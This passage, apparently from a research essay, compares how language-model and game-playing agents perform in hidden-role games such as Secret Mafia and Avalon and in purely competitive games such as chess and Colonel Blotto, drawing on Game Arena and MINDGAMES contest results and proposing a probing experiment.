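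Second-order beliefs matter in both kinds of game. Perolat and colleagues quote John von Neumann, who described real life as partly a matter of "asking yourself what is the other man going to think I mean to do". DeepNash gained from an opponent's mistaken belief about its Scout. ReBeL's public belief state contains a simple second-order belief because it includes the probabilities that an ideal observer, who knows ReBeL's strategy, should give to each of ReBeL's possible hands. The real opponent doesn't necessarily know that strategy, so these probabilities may be far from what the opponent thinks. Merlin has to judge the suspicions of four other players, some of whom he wants to inform.

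So hidden-role games require players to form beliefs about each other's allegiance, which purely competitive games do not. The argument gives much less reason to think that hidden-role games require more inference about hidden facts, or that bluffing depends on hidden roles.

### The same models in both kinds of game

If hidden-role and purely competitive games test different abilities, a model's rank in one should be a poor guide to its rank in the other. Game Arena, a public platform run by Kaggle with Google DeepMind, has language models play chess, Werewolf and two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026), which announced the Werewolf and poker tests on 2 February, reports that Google's own Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in both chess and Werewolf. The final poker ranking was due two days later, so the announcement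 supports a comparison of Werewolf with chess but not with poker.

Chess is purely competitive, but it has no hidden information. A model that follows instructions well and keeps track of a long game has an advantage in both chess and the hidden-role game, whatever it believes about other players, so the two rankings are unlikely to be independent. If they were independent, the same two of the ten models would have come top of both only one time in 45.

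In Vals AI's *Poker Agent* test, 17 models played 20,000 hands of poker, and GPT 5.2 had the highest rating. This doesn't mean that poker and Werewolf favour different models, because the two tests are by different organisations. Vals AI's test also has ten players at a table, so it isn't purely competitive in the sense used here.

*MINDGAMES* (2026) provides more detail. Its organisers and participants analyse a contest at the NeurIPS 2025 conference in which 76 teams entered 944 agents, including Arya and colleagues' Revac. One track consisted of Secret Mafia, a six-player game with two mafia members, a doctor, a detective and two villagers. The other combined three games:

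- In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly spread 20 troops over three battlefields, and whoever wins more fields wins the round. There are nine rounds.
- In a three-player prisoner's dilemma, players talk freely before each round and then choose whether to cooperate with each of the others.
- In Codenames, two pairs compete to identify secret words from one-word clues.

Colonel Blotto is the only purely competitive game of the four. A predictable player does badly at it. For example, an agent that always sent 7, 7 and 6 troops would lose to one that sent 8, 8 and 4. An agent can adapt to its opponent from round to round, and it can also protect itself by randomizing its allocations.

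In the final rankings of agents built on small open-weight models, three teams appear in both Colonel Blotto and Secret Mafia. Each team entered a different agent in each game.

| Team | Blotto rank (of 5) | Blotto games won | Mafia rank (of 7) | Mafia games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLGaming | 3 | 48.1% | 1 | 73.1% |
| Corleone | 4 | 39.9% | 6 | 32.9% |
| Odyssean | 5 | 1.3% | 3 | 46.2% |

RLGaming finished above the other two teams in both games, while Corleone and Odyssean swapped places. Two random rankings of three teams would agree at least this well half the time, so the table can't show whether a team's rank in one game predicts its rank in the other.

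The ranks also reflect whether an agent can make valid moves, a more basic skill than strategy. Odyssean's Blotto agent forfeited 77 of its 79 games by making invalid moves. Corleone's agent won about 73 of its 183 Blotto games, but its opponents forfeited 71 games, so it won only about 2 of the 112 games that nobody forfeited. The three higher-ranked agents never forfeited a Blotto game, so the top of that ranking is more trustworthy than the bottom.

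Errors were a worse problem in Secret Mafia. RLGaming's winning agent made errors in 4 of its 130 games, but at least one opponent made an error in 129 of them, and an opponent forfeited in 61. Games that broke off early lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with 8 to 12 in normal games. The organisers conclude that the Mafia ranking mostly reflects which agents survived other agents' mistakes.

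RLGaming also finished in the top three of both tracks in the division for models of any size, so its engineers evidently knew how to build reliable agents for several games. These rankings don't show whether an agent that infers roles well also plays well against a single known opponent. To find out, researchers would need to enter the same agent in both games and score only the games without errors.

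### What differs besides the roles

Even a careful comparison between Colonel Blotto and Secret Mafia would not show why an agent did better at one. The games differ in whether players know who is on which side, but also in the number of players, the use of teams and the role of language.

| Game | Players | Teams | Sides | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player poker, Stratego, Colonel Blotto | 2 | None | Public | None |
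| Dou dizhu | 3 | One against two | Public | None |
| Codenames | 4 | Two against two | Public | One-word clues |
| *MINDGAMES* prisoner's dilemma | 3 | None | None | Free |
| Avalon as DeepRole plays it | 5 | Three against two | Hidden | None |
| Secret Mafia | 6 | Two against four | Hidden | Free |

Dou dizhu, a Chinese card game in which one player competes against two partners, lets researchers study teamwork separately from hidden allegiance. Sokota and colleagues used the design of Ataraxos to build agents for dou dizhu and for Hanabi, a fully cooperative card game. The dou dizhu agent beat the best earlier programs, and the Hanabi agents set new records with two to five players. The design therefore doesn't depend on having a single opponent. But everyone in these games knows who is on which side, so the results don't show whether the design would work with hidden roles.

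Mafia members know everyone's allegiance and villagers don't, so comparing the two sides within one Mafia game removes some of these differences. *MINDGAMES* reports that one team raised its agent's win rate as a villager from 16 to 60 per cent, while its win rate as mafia stayed between 88 and 96 per cent. The agent kept an explicit record of its beliefs and goals, and the team had it improve itself in a loop. The result is consistent with uninformed players benefiting more from help with inference. But the mafia agent was already winning nearly every game and had little room to improve, and the two sides also have different jobs.

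Researchers could isolate the effect of hidden allegiance by training two groups of agents on the same game, one with everyone's role visible and the other with roles hidden. Rescue the General would suit this better than Avalon, because its teams still have to fight over the general when everyone can see who is red. In Avalon, good players who could see the roles would simply leave the evil players off every team. Both groups would use the same network, play the same number of games and receive a reward only for winning. Both should then have the same short period of practice with the roles hidden, since agents that had always seen the roles might otherwise do badly just because the missing information confused them. Next, both groups would observe the same recorded games with the roles hidden, and the researchers would train the same kind of probe to read the roles from each group's activations.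 If the probes identified roles more accurately in the group trained with hidden roles, and did better than a base-rate guess, those agents would have learned to track allegiance because the roles were hidden. Repeating the experiment with speech would show whether language adds to the effect.
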